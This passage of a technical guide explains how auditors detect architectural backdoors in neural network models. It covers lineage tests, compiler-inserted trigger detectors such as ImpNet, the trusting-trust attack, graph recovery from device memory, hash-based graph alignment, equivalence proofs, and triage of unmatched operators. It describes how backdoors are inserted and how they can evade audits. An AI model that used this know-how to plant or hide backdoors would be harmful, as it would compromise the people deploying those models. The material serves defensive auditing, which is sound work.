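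Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues developed a more robust version to handle this. Many language models pass each layer's input through two weight matrices and multiply the results unit by unit, so a shuffle that preserves behaviour has to reorder both matrices in the same way. The robust test pairs up the units of the two models once for each matrix and checks that the pairings agree. Its results are not exact p-values, but they behaved like p-values on 141 unrelated pairs of models and were almost zero for every related pair. The test still recognised a relative of Llama 2 after the researchers retrained any one of 32 components from scratch.

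Auditors can use packaged tools such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit for routine work. When the base model is unknown, the kit's scanning mode can search 150 stored fingerprints. The French outlet Clubic's *Cisco dévoile un « test ADN » pour modèles d'IA* reports 96.4% accuracy on 111 pairs of models, with four misses, all after drastic changes such as cutting a network from 12 layers to 4. According to Help Net Security, however, the kit classifies two models with identical architecture specifications as related before it examines any weights. If so, it would classify the first Llama and Llama 2 as related, so an auditor should make sure the weights are compared.

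A positive result from any of these tests means that two models are related, but either may descend from the other, or both from a third. A lineage test can also miss tampering, because an attacker can add operators to a finished model without changing its weights. The tampered copy would then pass as easily as the original.

### Flaws that both models share

Suppose the publisher of the nine-operator digit reader had inserted a tenth operator as a backdoor before releasing it. A customer fine-tunes the model honestly and has it audited against the signed release. Both graphs have ten operators, every operator has a match, and the residual is empty. The lineage test confirms the base, and the signature is valid. The audit works as intended but misses the backdoor because the reference also contains it.

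The same problem affects any comparison against an original. Liu and Tsai say that recreating a quantised file offers no protection if the full-precision weights were already malicious, because a faithful rebuild reproduces the attack exactly.

Rebuilding from reviewed source avoids this only if the build tools haven't been tampered with either. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into a program the machine can run, and developers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the previous one. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. One inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The other inserted both additions into the new compiler whenever it compiled the compiler's own source. Thompson could then delete both additions from the source, so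 that a reviewer would find nothing wrong, and the compromised compiler would still add them back when it compiled that source.

Childress and colleagues see the same danger in the tools that convert and compile neural networks. They describe ImpNet, a demonstration in which a compromised compiler adds a trigger detector while processing the graph, leaving the source code and training data clean. If the publisher and the auditor use the same compromised tool, the suspect model and the rebuilt reference will contain the same addition.

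David Wheeler answered Thompson in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) with a method for checking a suspect compiler that was supposedly produced by compiling its own source with itself. The checker first compiles that source with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting program will differ from the suspect in its machine code, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source prescribes. The checker then uses this program to compile the same source again. If the suspect corresponds to its source, it and the final program were both compiled from the same source by compilers that behave identically, so they should match byte for byte. If they differ, either the suspect doesn't correspond to its source or something harmless, such as a timestamp, caused the difference.

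The second compiler can have flaws, but it must translate this particular source faithfully and, above all, must not contain the same hidden additions. A perfect match proves only that the program corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

An auditor can borrow the idea by building two references with different software, for example by having one person export the reviewed source and another reimplement the architecture in a different framework. Exporters don't export themselves, so there is no second round to make the files identical, and the auditor has to compare canonical forms instead of bytes. A backdoor in the suspect then escapes detection only if both references also contain it. If, for illustration, each reference independently had a 1 in 100 chance of containing it, both would contain it 1 time in 10,000. If both programmers had copied the same repository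 or used the same compromised exporter, the chance would still be about 1 in 100. The auditor should therefore find out where the code and tools for each reference came from before treating the references as independent.

Chip makers also face this problem. A company that sends a design to an outside factory may get back chips with extra circuitry, known as a hardware Trojan. For a long time, the standard way to find one was to compare each chip with a "golden" chip known to be good. *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal et al., 2007) proposed measuring the power consumption and other physical signals of a few chips, then taking those chips apart to confirm that they matched the design. If they did, their measurements became the reference for the rest of the batch.

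A model auditor can inspect a file without destroying it, and two copies of a file are exactly alike, whereas natural variation between chips can mask a small Trojan. Checking golden chips against their design won't reveal a Trojan that someone put in the design itself, because the dismantled chips would match it. Golden chips can also be hard to obtain, so researchers developed methods that don't need them, some of which compare similar regions of the same chip.

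### When no reference exists

A newly designed model usually has no earlier release and no independent implementation. If its developer provides the source, an auditor can still review the source and rebuild the graph from it with different tools. This would catch anything someone added during export or afterwards, although the design itself would remain unverified.

Parts of the model may also have their own reference models. Schulz and Evans ran their method on about 50,000 ONNX files from Hugging Face and found that it could recognise separate components within one model. For instance, a system for reading text in images contained a ResNet that fed into a known design for processing sequences. An auditor could compare each part with a public version and concentrate on the connections between the parts.

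Similar regions of a network can be checked against each other, as on a chip. A language model may repeat the same block of operators 32 times, so an extra operator in one block would stand out against the other 31. The comparison would miss a change made to every block, and it doesn't cover the operators before the first block or after the last. Leaving those operators unchecked is risky because many trigger detectors read the raw input or the output scores.

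For these parts, the auditor has to use checks that need no reference, such as searching the graph for suspicious branches or screening the weights for signs of a backdoor. The developer can spare later auditors this difficulty by having someone independent review the graph before training, then signing it and keeping it with the source code.

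## Recovering and aligning the two graphs

A computer can compare two prepared graphs quickly, so most of the work is preparing them. If the graphs use different notation, the comparison lists many meaningless differences. If the auditor reads the suspect network's graph at the wrong stage, that graph may match the reference but not be the one that actually runs.

### Listing what the package contains

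A model usually comes as a folder of files, several of which can change what the model computes. Akella observes in *Forensic Detection and Mitigation of Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* that developers often vet only the weight files and trust thousands of lines of accompanying code. An attacker can also put a backdoor in the code that prepares the input or processes the output. The auditor should therefore list every file, record its hash and work out what it does before comparing anything.

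| Part of the package | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Operators, attributes, connections, and any graphs nested inside operators | The comparison is mainly about these |
| Tensors | Name, shape, number format and location of every array | An array that the reference lacks may belong to a trigger detector |
| Adapters | Which layers they change, and whether someone has merged them into the weights | A separate adapter adds operators to the graph |
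| Tokenizer | Vocabulary and rules for splitting text | It changes the input before the graph begins |
| Configuration | Settings that select layers, branches or kernels | The same code can produce different graphs |
| Custom code | Operators, layers, and loading and processing functions | The graph may show only an operator's name |

Adapters are small sets of extra weights that developers train instead of retraining the whole model. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to an existing weight matrix. If the developer keeps the adapter separate, each adapted layer has extra matrix products and an Add operation that the base model lacks. After checking that the adapter contains only LoRA's matrices, the auditor can merge it into the weights and then compare the graphs.

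An implementation can also ignore a configuration setting. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compared the code for the same language models in two widely used libraries, Transformers and vLLM. They found that when the user selected certain faster kernels (a kernel is the low-level program that carries out an operator), both libraries silently ignored a GPT-2 setting that scales attention scores. The auditor should therefore recover the graph under the settings the deployed system will use, including the choice of kernel.

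Custom code can be the largest item on the list. An ONNX file may name a custom operator, but the program that runs the file needs a separate implementation of it. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev et al., 2026) describes a drone whose software had 59,054 functions in memory, of which 342 belonged to its vision model. That model was derived from the public model YOLOv5, with nine new classes, eight new functions and three changed ones. An investigator who knows the base model therefore has about twenty pieces of code to read closely.

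### Choosing the stage to compare

A framework builds a model from source code, an exporter writes it to a file, and a compiler converts the file into an intermediate representation, a graph in the compiler's own notation. The compiler then rewrites that graph for speed, breaks it into loops and memory operations, and produces machine code. An attacker can add operators at any of these steps, and an audit can't detect anything added after the stage it examines. Childress and colleagues cite scans of models whose architecture was benign until a tampered export tool added dormant operators while writing the file.

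The compiler attack mentioned earlier, *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), inserted a backdoor later still, during compilation. It used a modified version of TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks. The weights and the exported file were clean because the backdoor didn't exist until someone compiled the model. The backdoor worked on every triggered input and changed nothing on ordinary ones. Ordinary testing had almost no chance of setting it off, because the image trigger was as hard to guess as the results of 300 coin tosses, and the much simpler text trigger did not occur once in Wikipedia.

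The researchers then compiled BERT, a language model, for ordinary PC processors and used Ghidra, a reverse-engineering tool, to look for the backdoor in the machine code. The top level of the program looked the same as in a clean copy. One function further down called three extra functions, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000. The whole program had tens of thousands of lines. The extra functions had recognisable names, but an attacker who distributes the compiled program can remove those, and Ghidra already could not find proper names for 114 of the program's functions. Clifford and colleagues consider finding such a backdoor in compiled code intractable in general, but possible for someone who already knows the precise attack.

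The auditor should therefore compare the latest form of the model that is still a readable graph. TVM can compile the whole model into one binary, or it can save the top-level graph as a readable file and compile only the functions the graph calls. Clifford and colleagues chose the single binary for their attack because it makes the graph much harder to reconstruct, so an auditor has good reason to ask for the readable file.

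A compiler can also make changes below the graph level. Clifford and colleagues designed a backdoor of this kind, but TVM lacked a feature it needed to work. If a supplier offers only a binary, the safest course is to obtain the export, audit it, compile it with a trusted compiler and run the result instead of the supplier's binary. The reference must also be at the same stage as the suspect, and the earlier advice about independent tools applies to the compiler too.

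### Recovering the graph

An auditor who can run the model's code can trace it. A tracing tool runs the model on sample inputs and records every operation, including the arithmetic between layers that a summary of the model leaves out. But the record covers only the path those inputs take. Zhan and colleagues captured graphs with TorchDynamo, a PyTorch tool, and used them to look for 13 known bugs in language-model code, but missed three. Two were in branches their inputs didn't activate, such as one that Phi-3.5 uses only for long texts, and the third was in the code that loads the weights, which runs before the graph begins.

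This limitation matters more in an audit than in a search for bugs. If an attacker's code checks for the trigger with an ordinary conditional, a trace made with an input that lacks the trigger won't contain the malicious branch. The auditor should read the source for conditions that depend on the input and check whether the reference has the same ones.

An exported file contains every operator that can run from it, whether or not a sample input activates it. Schulz and Evans rebuild the graph from such a file in two passes. The first creates a node for every operation, with its name and type, and the second adds an edge wherever one operation takes another's output as input. A search that follows edges forward from the model's input would miss any branch that starts from a stored constant, so they also go through all the nodes that this search does not reach.

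Schulz and Evans use Netron to view a model's structure. A diagram helps an auditor navigate the model, but the comparison should use the full list of nodes because some drawing tools, like torchviz, leave out operators without weights.

Sometimes there is no file to read, because the supplier has encrypted it or the device has kept training the model since its release. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, recover such models from a snapshot of the device's memory. Graphics processors store weights in long continuous stretches with no marked boundaries between tensors. Their tool, AiP, therefore starts in the main memory, where it finds the object that represents the whole model and follows it down to the individual layers. The layers' records give each tensor's name, shape and number of elements, which the tool uses to locate and extract the weights.

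AiP then loads the recovered model on the investigator's own computer. It recovered all 30 test models correctly, and recovery and reloading took at most about six hours. Those models are small by current standards; the largest has 94 million weights. The method also assumes that the device uses a common framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and that nobody has disguised the framework.

AiP doesn't recover custom code, so a model with unusual layers may not run afterwards. ZEN, the tool that examined the drone, recovers that code from memory too. It then compares the result with a library of known base models and lists what has changed. It identified the right base for all 21 models in its evaluation, even when developers had customised up to 83.3% of a model. This could help an auditor who doesn't know which reference to use. However, ZEN requires an untampered memory snapshot. Its list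 also shows differences in code, so the auditor still has to compare the graphs.

CherryPAI, the tool that Akella describes, comes closer to a complete structural audit. It needs no source code because it rebuilds the graph from compiled bytecode, the form in which Python programs run. It then looks for paths and operators that deviate from the expected architecture. But Akella lists the official publication as "coming soon" and gives no test results, so an auditor can't yet judge how often the tool misses a backdoor or raises a false alarm.

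### Rewriting both graphs into canonical form

Compilers and exporters often change a graph without changing what it computes. The auditor undoes these changes, or makes the same ones in the reference, by applying one set of rewriting rules to both graphs. Every rule must preserve the output for every input. A rule that removed operators because they had no effect on a thousand test images would also remove a dormant backdoor. The auditor should keep the original graphs and a log of every rewrite so that someone else can check the work.

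Constant folding computes the result of any operator whose inputs never change and stores that result in the operator's place. If a graph multiplies 28 by 28 to get the length of a row of pixels, the rewritten graph stores 784. This removes many small operators that exporters leave behind. A stored trigger pattern survives folding because any chain of operators that produced it becomes a single array, which the reference lacks.

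Batch normalisation is a common step after a convolution. It rescales each channel of the convolution's output using an average μ and a variance σ² measured during training, and two learned numbers, γ and β. These four are fixed once training ends, so a compiler can merge the step into the convolution's weights w and biases b:

w′ = s·w and b′ = s·(b − μ) + β, where s = γ / √(σ² + ε).

The constant ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a convolution multiplies a number by 4 and adds 1, and the normalisation then subtracts 5, multiplies by 1.5 and adds 7. An input of 2 becomes 9 after the convolution and 13 after the normalisation. A single convolution that multiplies by 6 and adds 1 also turns 2 into 13, and it matches the original pair for every other input.

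Merging normalisation into a convolution cannot be undone from the merged weights alone, so if the suspect's normalisation is already merged, the auditor merges the reference's too. The merge is valid only when no other operator reads the convolution's output. If a bypass in the suspect reads it, the normalisation must stay separate, and the auditor can use the normalisation left in the canonical graph to locate the bypass.

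The auditor also converts both graphs to the same version of the operator set, so that an Add means the same thing in each, and checks the operators' attributes. One bug that Zhan and colleagues reproduced came from two versions of GELU, a function similar to ReLU. The exact version and a common approximation have the same name, and only an attribute distinguishes them.

Fused kernels are harder to deal with. Compilers often combine several operators, such as a convolution, the addition of its biases and an activation function, into one kernel that runs faster. If the documentation defines the kernel precisely, the auditor can replace it with the operators it combines. In a simple case from GPT-2, the Transformers library computes a layer with an operator named addmm, while vLLM uses one named linear and stores the same weights transposed. A rewriting rule can turn either into the other.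 But vLLM also computes attention in a single kernel whose internal steps don't appear in the graph. The auditor has to obtain that kernel's code from a trusted source or treat the kernel as unverified.

### Aligning the graphs with hashes

After this preparation, a program can match most operators by giving each one a hash that depends on its surroundings. The forward hash F of an operator v combines v's type, its attributes, the shapes of its weights and output, and the forward hashes of the operators u₁ to uₖ that supply its inputs.

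F(v) = H(type, attributes, shapes, F(u₁), …, F(uₖ))

H is a standard cryptographic hash function. The calculation starts at the model's input, which gets a fixed label, and proceeds towards the output, so each operator's hash covers everything before it. The hash includes only the shapes of learned weights, so fine-tuning doesn't change it. For constants that belong to the design, such as how many positions to shift an array, it includes the values. For operators such as Add, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter, the program sorts the input hashes first.

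The weakness of the forward hash is that an inserted operator changes the hash of every operator after it. An operator's backward hash B is computed in the other direction. It combines the operator's description with the backward hashes of the operators w₁ to wₘ that read its output, and with the input position (p₁ to pₘ) at which each of them reads it.

B(v) = H(type, attributes, shapes, (B(w₁), p₁), …, (B(wₘ), pₘ))

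The program sorts the pairs because their order has no meaning. An insertion changes the backward hashes of the operators that lead into it, but not those of the operators after it. An operator is accounted for if either of its hashes matches one in the reference, and the rest go into the residual.

Suppose the reference is a small image classifier with nine operators: Conv, BatchNorm, ReLU, Conv, BatchNorm, ReLU, Pool, Flatten and Linear. (Conv is a convolution, Flatten turns a block of numbers into a single row, and Linear is a matrix product with biases.) The suspect has eleven operators. Someone has merged both BatchNorms into the convolutions and added a chain of three operators, A, B and C, that starts at the raw input. A new Add operator combines the chain's output with the main path just before Linear.

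The raw counts differ by two, but this is misleading because the suspect has lost two operators and gained four. Merging the BatchNorms in the reference graph reduces it to seven operators, while the suspect is already in canonical form and keeps its eleven.

| Operator in the suspect | Reads from | Forward match | Backward match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv 1 | input | yes | no |
| ReLU 1 | Conv 1 | yes | no |
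| Conv 2 | ReLU 1 | yes | no |
| ReLU 2 | Conv 2 | yes | no |
| Pool | ReLU 2 | yes | no |
| Flatten | Pool | yes | no |
| A | input | no | no |
| B | A | no | no |
| C | B | no | no |
| Add | Flatten and C | no | no |
| Linear | Add | no | yes |

The forward hashes match six operators, from the first Conv to Flatten. Linear fails the forward test because its input now comes from Add, but it matches backward because it still produces the model's output. The residual is A, B, C and Add, the four inserted operators. Without the canonical form, at most the first Conv and Linear would have matched, leaving nine of the suspect's eleven operators to explain.

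The residual also includes connections. The suspect has six that the reference lacks: input to A, A to B, B to C, C to Add, Flatten to Add, and Add to Linear. It lacks one that the reference has, Flatten to Linear. An auditor who checked only the operators would miss an attack that rewired existing operators without adding any.

#### Duplicates and parallel branches

Each operator in the reference can be matched to only one operator in the suspect. Suppose someone added a second Softmax after the one that ends the digit reader from earlier. The first Softmax would match the reference Softmax by its forward hash, and the second would match it by its backward hash, because the second now produces the output. A program that accepted both matches would report an empty residual despite the extra operator. The same problem arises when an attacker copies an existing operator and connects the copy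 to the same input, since the original and the copy then have the same forward hash.

Operators can also share a hash for harmless reasons. The attention layers of many language models start with three matrix products that take the same input and have weights of the same shape. Their forward hashes are identical, but later operators use the three results differently, so their backward hashes usually differ. Neither hash can distinguish two branches with the same structure that meet at an Add. This doesn't affect the graph comparison as long as the numbers agree, but when the auditor later subtracts one model's weights from the other's, swapped branches would make identical weights look very different. The auditor can pair the branches by tensor name or choose the pairing that gives the smaller difference.

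#### Several changes at once

The two hashes isolate a single change well but work less well when there are several. The two versions of ResNet50 discussed earlier differ in only a few operators in each of three blocks. Forward hashes stop matching at the first of these blocks, and backward hashes stop matching at the last, so everything between them ends up in the residual. An interleaved backdoor, with fragments in different parts of the graph, would have the same effect.

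The auditor can deal with this by working through the differences in order. After examining and recording the first one, the auditor assigns the same hash to both graphs at each point where they rejoin, then recalculates all the later hashes. For the two ResNets, this reduces the residual to the operators that themselves differ. The auditor must not treat the recorded difference as harmless just because the graphs agree again afterwards.

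### Proving that different graphs are equivalent

Comparing hashes can confirm that two graphs have the same structure, but not that two different structures compute the same thing. Applying a fixed set of rewriting rules in a fixed order will always miss some harmless variations. Researchers have therefore adapted equality saturation, a technique that keeps all the equivalent forms of a computation together. It stores them in an e-graph, a data structure that groups equal expressions into classes.

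The program puts both graphs into one e-graph and marks the corresponding inputs and weights as equal. If two operators of the same type and settings have equal inputs, their outputs must also be equal, so the program merges their classes. It then applies every rewriting rule it can. A rule might equate a MatMul followed by an Add with a single Gemm with suitable settings. Each new equality may lead to others further along, and the program continues until it finds no more. If the outputs of the two models end up in the same class, the models are equivalent. *HEC* (2025), which applies the method to ordinary programs, explains that this equivalence holds for all inputs. It therefore covers inputs with a trigger that the auditor has never seen.

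Matching shapes are much weaker evidence, because arrays with the same shape can have different contents. For example, exchanging the rows and columns of an array with the rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 gives the rows 1, 4; 2, 5; and 3, 6. Reading the original numbers off in order and cutting them into rows of two gives 1, 2; 3, 4; and 5, 6. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a real bug of this kind in Amazon's software, where the wrong rearrangement could give incorrect outputs without any error message. A node-by-node hash would show that the operators or their settings differ, but not whether the difference matters, which equality saturation can often determine.

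The published tools look for mistakes that honest programmers make, mostly when splitting a large model across many processors. The tools use the simple single-processor version of the model as the reference.

| Tool | Graphs compared | Reported time | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalify (Zulkifli and colleagues) | One processor and 32 cores | 48 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B; 2 minutes 37 seconds for Llama-3.1-405B | Written by hand |
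| Entangle | One processor and several | 10 to 245 seconds for models including GPT and Llama-3 | Written by hand |
| EMERGE (Zhan and colleagues) | Transformers and vLLM | 11 seconds for a small GPT-2; 350 seconds for Mistral 12B | Generated; 64 of 86 proved, 22 only tested |

These times are short enough for a routine audit. Scalify ran on a six-core computer with 16 GB of memory. It can handle a model with 405 billion weights because its running time depends on the number of layers, not the size of the tensors, and because it reuses its results for repeated layers. Zulkifli and colleagues say that *TrainVerify* (2025), which checks a plan for distributed training against a specification by formal proof, can take days on a model of that size. Scalify also located 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software.

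A proof can fail even when the models are equivalent. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two to Entangle*, describe their tool, Entangle, as sound but not complete, meaning that it never approves a wrong implementation but may reject a correct one. It assumes, among other things, that both graphs perform their operations in the same order and have gone through the same optimisations. If a compiler has fused operators only in the suspect model, Entangle may raise a false alarm. An auditor would do better to put both graphs into canonical form before running it.

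When a proof fails, the auditor can still use the location of the failure. Scalify reports only the unverified operators whose inputs are all verified. In the example above, that would be A, the start of the inserted chain. B, C, Add and Linear each have an unverified input, so the tool would leave them out, and the auditor would find them by following the chain from A.

Fine-tuned models need an extra step because EMERGE pairs the two models' weights by comparing their values, which no longer match after fine-tuning. The auditor can instead load the reference's weights into both graphs for the proof. A successful proof then shows that the graphs compute the same function whenever they hold the same weights, but it doesn't cover the suspect's own fine-tuned weights. The proof also treats arithmetic as exact, whereas real processors round their results, so the outputs may still differ slightly.

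EMERGE carries another risk when the suspect may be malicious. It runs both graphs on sample inputs and looks for results that agree to within a tolerance of 0.01. If no existing rule explains the agreement, it writes a new one and tries to prove it. If it can't prove the rule, as with most attention kernels, it tests the rule on random inputs. In the example, Flatten and the inserted Add would have almost identical outputs unless the trigger was present. EMERGE might therefore propose a rule that treats them as equal, test it on random inputs that never contain the trigger, and accept the backdoor as a harmless difference in notation.

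Zhan and colleagues saw no false rules in their tests, but they acknowledge that rules accepted through testing alone may be wrong, and they report no tests on backdoored models. Their tool labels each rule as proved or only tested and lets users inspect the full list, so an auditor can rely on the proved rules and read the others one by one. A tested rule is plausible if it replaces a single known kernel with its documented equivalent, but a rule that removes a chain of operators that starts at the raw input belongs in the residual.

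## Deciding whether a difference is harmless

The auditor learns from a residual where two graphs differ, but not why. An attacker may have added the unmatched operators, or a converter may have written them because the new format had no single equivalent operator. Rewriting the graphs into canonical form removes only the harmless differences that someone anticipated. The auditor should first look for an ordinary cause of each remaining difference, then test whatever that cause doesn't explain.

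### Ordinary causes of a residual

Converting a model between formats can turn one operator into several. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of PyTorch's max function, which finds the largest value in each row and its position. The ONNX version needs two operators, ReduceMax for the value and ArgMax for the position, so the converted graph branches where the original had a single step.

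The ONNX Optimizer, the standard tool for simplifying exported graphs, mostly makes them smaller. *OODTE* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) describes its 47 passes, each of which makes one kind of change throughout the graph. Some merge neighbouring operators, and others delete operators that do nothing or whose results are unused. By default the tool runs only these two kinds of pass, so optimisation is unlikely to explain an extra branch.

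Quantisation adds operators in many places because it converts numbers to a smaller format before each quantised layer and back again after it. Developers also add components on purpose, such as an adapter, a new output layer, or the arithmetic that prepares an image for the network.

| Cause | What it usually leaves | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Two or three operators in place of one; rearrangements of arrays around a layer | A new path between distant parts of the graph |
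| Optimisation | Merged or missing operators | An extra branch |
| Quantisation | The same small group of operators at every quantised layer | A group at one layer that does something different from the rest |
| Adapter | Two narrow matrix products and an Add at each adapted layer | A chain of operators without weights that starts at the raw input |
| New output layer or second output | Operators with learned weights that read late features and end at an output | A connection from there back into the main path |
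| Built-in preprocessing | A subtraction and a division right after the input | A second route by which the input skips the first layers |

The best evidence that a difference has an ordinary cause comes from reproducing it. The auditor asks which tool, version and settings the developer used, applies them to the reference and compares the graphs again. If the difference disappears, the tool accounts for it, provided the auditor's copy is clean. When optimisation changes a model's outputs, Louloudakis and Rajan's program reruns the optimiser one pass at a time until it finds the pass responsible. An auditor can use the same procedure to trace a structural difference.

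Conversion and optimisation tools can also accidentally change what a model computes. Jajal and colleagues converted 1,605 public models from PyTorch and TensorFlow to ONNX and report that the outputs of 20 (about 1%) then differed from the original's by more than one ten-millionth. The same was true of 320 of 3,544 randomly generated models (9%). Louloudakis and Rajan ran the ONNX Optimizer on 130 well-known models and found different outputs in 34 of them (26%). In another 9% of cases, the optimiser crashed or wrote an invalid model. They traced these problems to 15 bugs, 14 of them previously unknown.

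The two studies tested different tools and used different measures, so their rates aren't comparable. Both counted changed outputs rather than changed graphs, and a conversion can alter a graph without altering any result, as the max example shows. Their results still give an auditor good reason not to treat a changed output as evidence of tampering. Jajal and colleagues also examined 200 reported converter faults and placed 74% of them in the step that replaces each operator with its ONNX equivalent. A fault in that step should affect only the operator concerned and its immediate neighbours, so it is unlikely to explain a long bypass.

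### Testing what remains

If no ordinary cause explains a residual, the auditor can ask the following questions about it, ordered roughly from the least work to the most.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does any path lead from it to an output? | Continue testing | Harmless, because it can't affect a result |
| Does it read the raw input and rejoin the network late? | Suspicious | Weak reassurance |
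| Is it a stack of operators without weights? | Suspicious, unless it is a known function | More like an ordinary layer, whose weights still need checking |
| Is its output constant on ordinary data? | Harmless if it's provably constant on all data; otherwise very suspicious | It does some ordinary work, and might do something else too |
| Does removing it leave ordinary outputs unchanged? | The user can do without it | It does some ordinary work, and might do something else too |

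#### Where it starts and ends

A backdoor that has to survive retraining must rely on data whose meaning doesn't depend on the weights. Langford and colleagues therefore advise defenders to trace such data, mainly the raw input and the final scores, and to check that nothing interferes with it between those points and the trainable layers. This is manageable because only a few parts of a typical network handle such data.

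A residual elsewhere may still be a backdoor, because some attackers don't need their backdoor to survive retraining. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, by Küchler and colleagues, describes a language-model backdoor that reads intermediate results from the first attention layer, after learned weights have transformed the text. The attacker has the finished model and can run it to see what the trigger looks like at that point. The backdoor keeps working if the user deploys the model without further training, because those weights don't change.

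#### Stacked operators without weights

Langford and colleagues suggest banning sequences of several operators without learned weights, since precise trigger detectors consist of such sequences. They acknowledge that some harmless functions have the same form and propose a list of exceptions. Their example is Mish, an alternative to ReLU that computes x · tanh(softplus(x)), where softplus is a smoothed version of ReLU. When a model is exported, Mish may become three operators in a row.

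An auditor can recognise the activation function Mish because its formula is published, it acts on each number separately, and it normally appears in the same form after many layers. A stack of operations that occurs only once, or that combines values from different parts of an image, needs more explanation. Object detectors often raise false suspicion because many end with a lot of arithmetic that turns scores into box positions.

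#### Constant on ordinary data

The auditor next runs a few thousand ordinary inputs and records the residual's output at the point where it rejoins the network. If this output never changes, the residual may be dead code or a detector that none of these inputs triggered. More ordinary inputs won't tell these apart, but interval arithmetic sometimes will. It calculates the lowest and highest values that each operator could produce for any permitted input.

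Suppose every pixel lies between 0 and 1, and a branch subtracts 2 from a pixel and then applies ReLU. The subtraction gives a result between −2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The branch therefore outputs 0 for every permitted image, including any with a trigger, and the auditor can dismiss it. A branch that outputs 0 for every test image but has a calculated range of 0 to 40 could be a dormant detector.

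The second branch may not be able to reach 40, because simple interval arithmetic treats repeated uses of a value as if they were independent. If a branch subtracts a pixel from itself, for example, the answer is always 0, but the calculated range is −1 to 1. A range of a single value therefore proves that a branch's output is constant, while a wide range is only a reason to read the branch closely. The proof covers only the input range used in the calculation. If the server accepts a pixel value of 3, the harmless branch above outputs 1.

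#### Removing it

In the eleven-operator classifier from the alignment example, the residual consisted of a chain of three operators (A, B and C) and the Add that joined the chain to the main path. To remove it, the auditor deletes those four operators and connects Flatten directly to Linear, as in the reference. If the residual's usual output is a nonzero constant, the auditor substitutes that constant. The auditor then runs the original and edited models on the same ordinary inputs and should compare their numerical outputs, because two models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes.

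A residual isn't necessarily harmless if removing it leaves the outputs unchanged, because the same is true of a well-made backdoor. If the outputs do change, the residual contributes to the network's ordinary computation, as a benign extra layer would. It could still be part of a backdoor, because an imperfect trigger detector can leak a little signal all the time, as Childress and colleagues point out. An attacker could also hide a detector inside a useful layer.

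The test is most useful for deciding what to do. If the model works equally well without the residual, the user can deploy that version, and nobody has to establish whether the residual was malicious. The auditor should keep the original file as evidence.

#### Further precautions

Langford and colleagues recommend inspecting the graph after all optimisations, and they consider compiled graphs among the easiest places to spot separate or interleaved paths. They caution that the method isn't foolproof, because many harmless graphs, including YOLOv5's, look suspicious. This limitation matters most to an auditor who has no reference model.

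They would also ban hypernetworks, in which one network calculates the weights of another, because these let an input reprogram the model. In a graph, an auditor would look for a layer that takes its weights from another operator instead of a stored array. A blanket rule against multiplying two calculated arrays would reject every ordinary language model, because attention layers do this too.

If the auditor can't decide, Langford and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by adding small trainable layers before the model's input and after its output, so that the trigger is likely to reach the detector in a distorted form. They say in one passage that this disrupts their backdoors while preserving accuracy. In their advice to practitioners, they say more cautiously that it slightly reduces performance and only partially disables the backdoors.

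### Checking one property without a reference

An auditor can also check, without a reference model, whether a graph has a property that every acceptable model should have. For example, users whose requests share a batch must not affect each other's results. Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that tries to prove this from the graph in an ONNX file.

The program labels each user with a number. For every array in the graph, it keeps a second array of the same shape that records whose data could have influenced each element. The weights belong to no user, so they start with a neutral label. The program then works through the graph, applying a rule for each type of operator. ReLU leaves the labels as they are, and Add combines the labels of the two numbers it adds. A matrix product combines the labels of all the elements that contribute to each result, and an operator that rearranges data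 rearranges the labels in the same way. If each user's output ends up with only that user's label, the program has proved that the users are isolated.

Storing every label for each number would take too much memory, so the program stores only the lowest and the highest. For a value that depends on user 2 alone, both are 2. If an Add combines it with a value from user 5, the lowest is 2 and the highest is 5, which shows that data from different users have mixed. These two labels don't show whether users 3 and 4 were also involved, but detecting the mixing doesn't require that. The mixing stays detectable because later operators never raise the lowest label or reduce the highest.

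Küchler and colleagues ran the program on 1,680 ONNX files from 519 public Hugging Face repositories. It proved 361 files safe, found leaks in 269 and reached neither result for the other 1,050. The program needs fixed array sizes, an identifiable batch dimension and a rule for every operator, and it could fail to reach a result if any of these was missing. The leaking files make up 16% of the total but 43% of those with a result, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for public models in general.

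The leaks came from an ordinary operator, DynamicQuantizeLinear, which converts numbers to 8-bit integers. It sets the size of its rounding steps from the smallest and largest values in the whole array, which includes every user's data, so one user's input can change another user's result. Suppose one user's values run from 0 to 10. If they are processed alone, the operator rounds them in steps of about 0.04. If another user's values in the same batch reach 1,000, the steps grow to about 3.9, and the first user's 1.2 becomes 0.

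Küchler and colleagues regard this leak as unintended and potentially difficult to exploit. It shows that a difference can have an innocent cause and still be a defect. An 8-bit copy of a model will contain this operator where the full-precision reference doesn't, and quantisation fully explains the difference. The auditor should still report the leak if the model will run on a shared server. One remedy is to fix the scale in advance, so that it no longer depends on other users' inputs in the batch.

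Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a 32-processor server, so the method is practical. But each proof covers only one set of input sizes. An attacker could design a backdoor that activates only at other sizes, so Küchler and colleagues say that users must check every variant they deploy. The proof also depends on a compiler and server that can be trusted. The program may raise a false alarm when one user's data enter a calculation and then cancel out. It also doesn't look for backdoors that affect only the attacker's own result, so it would pass the number-plate reader described at the beginning.

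### What a scanner's alert is worth

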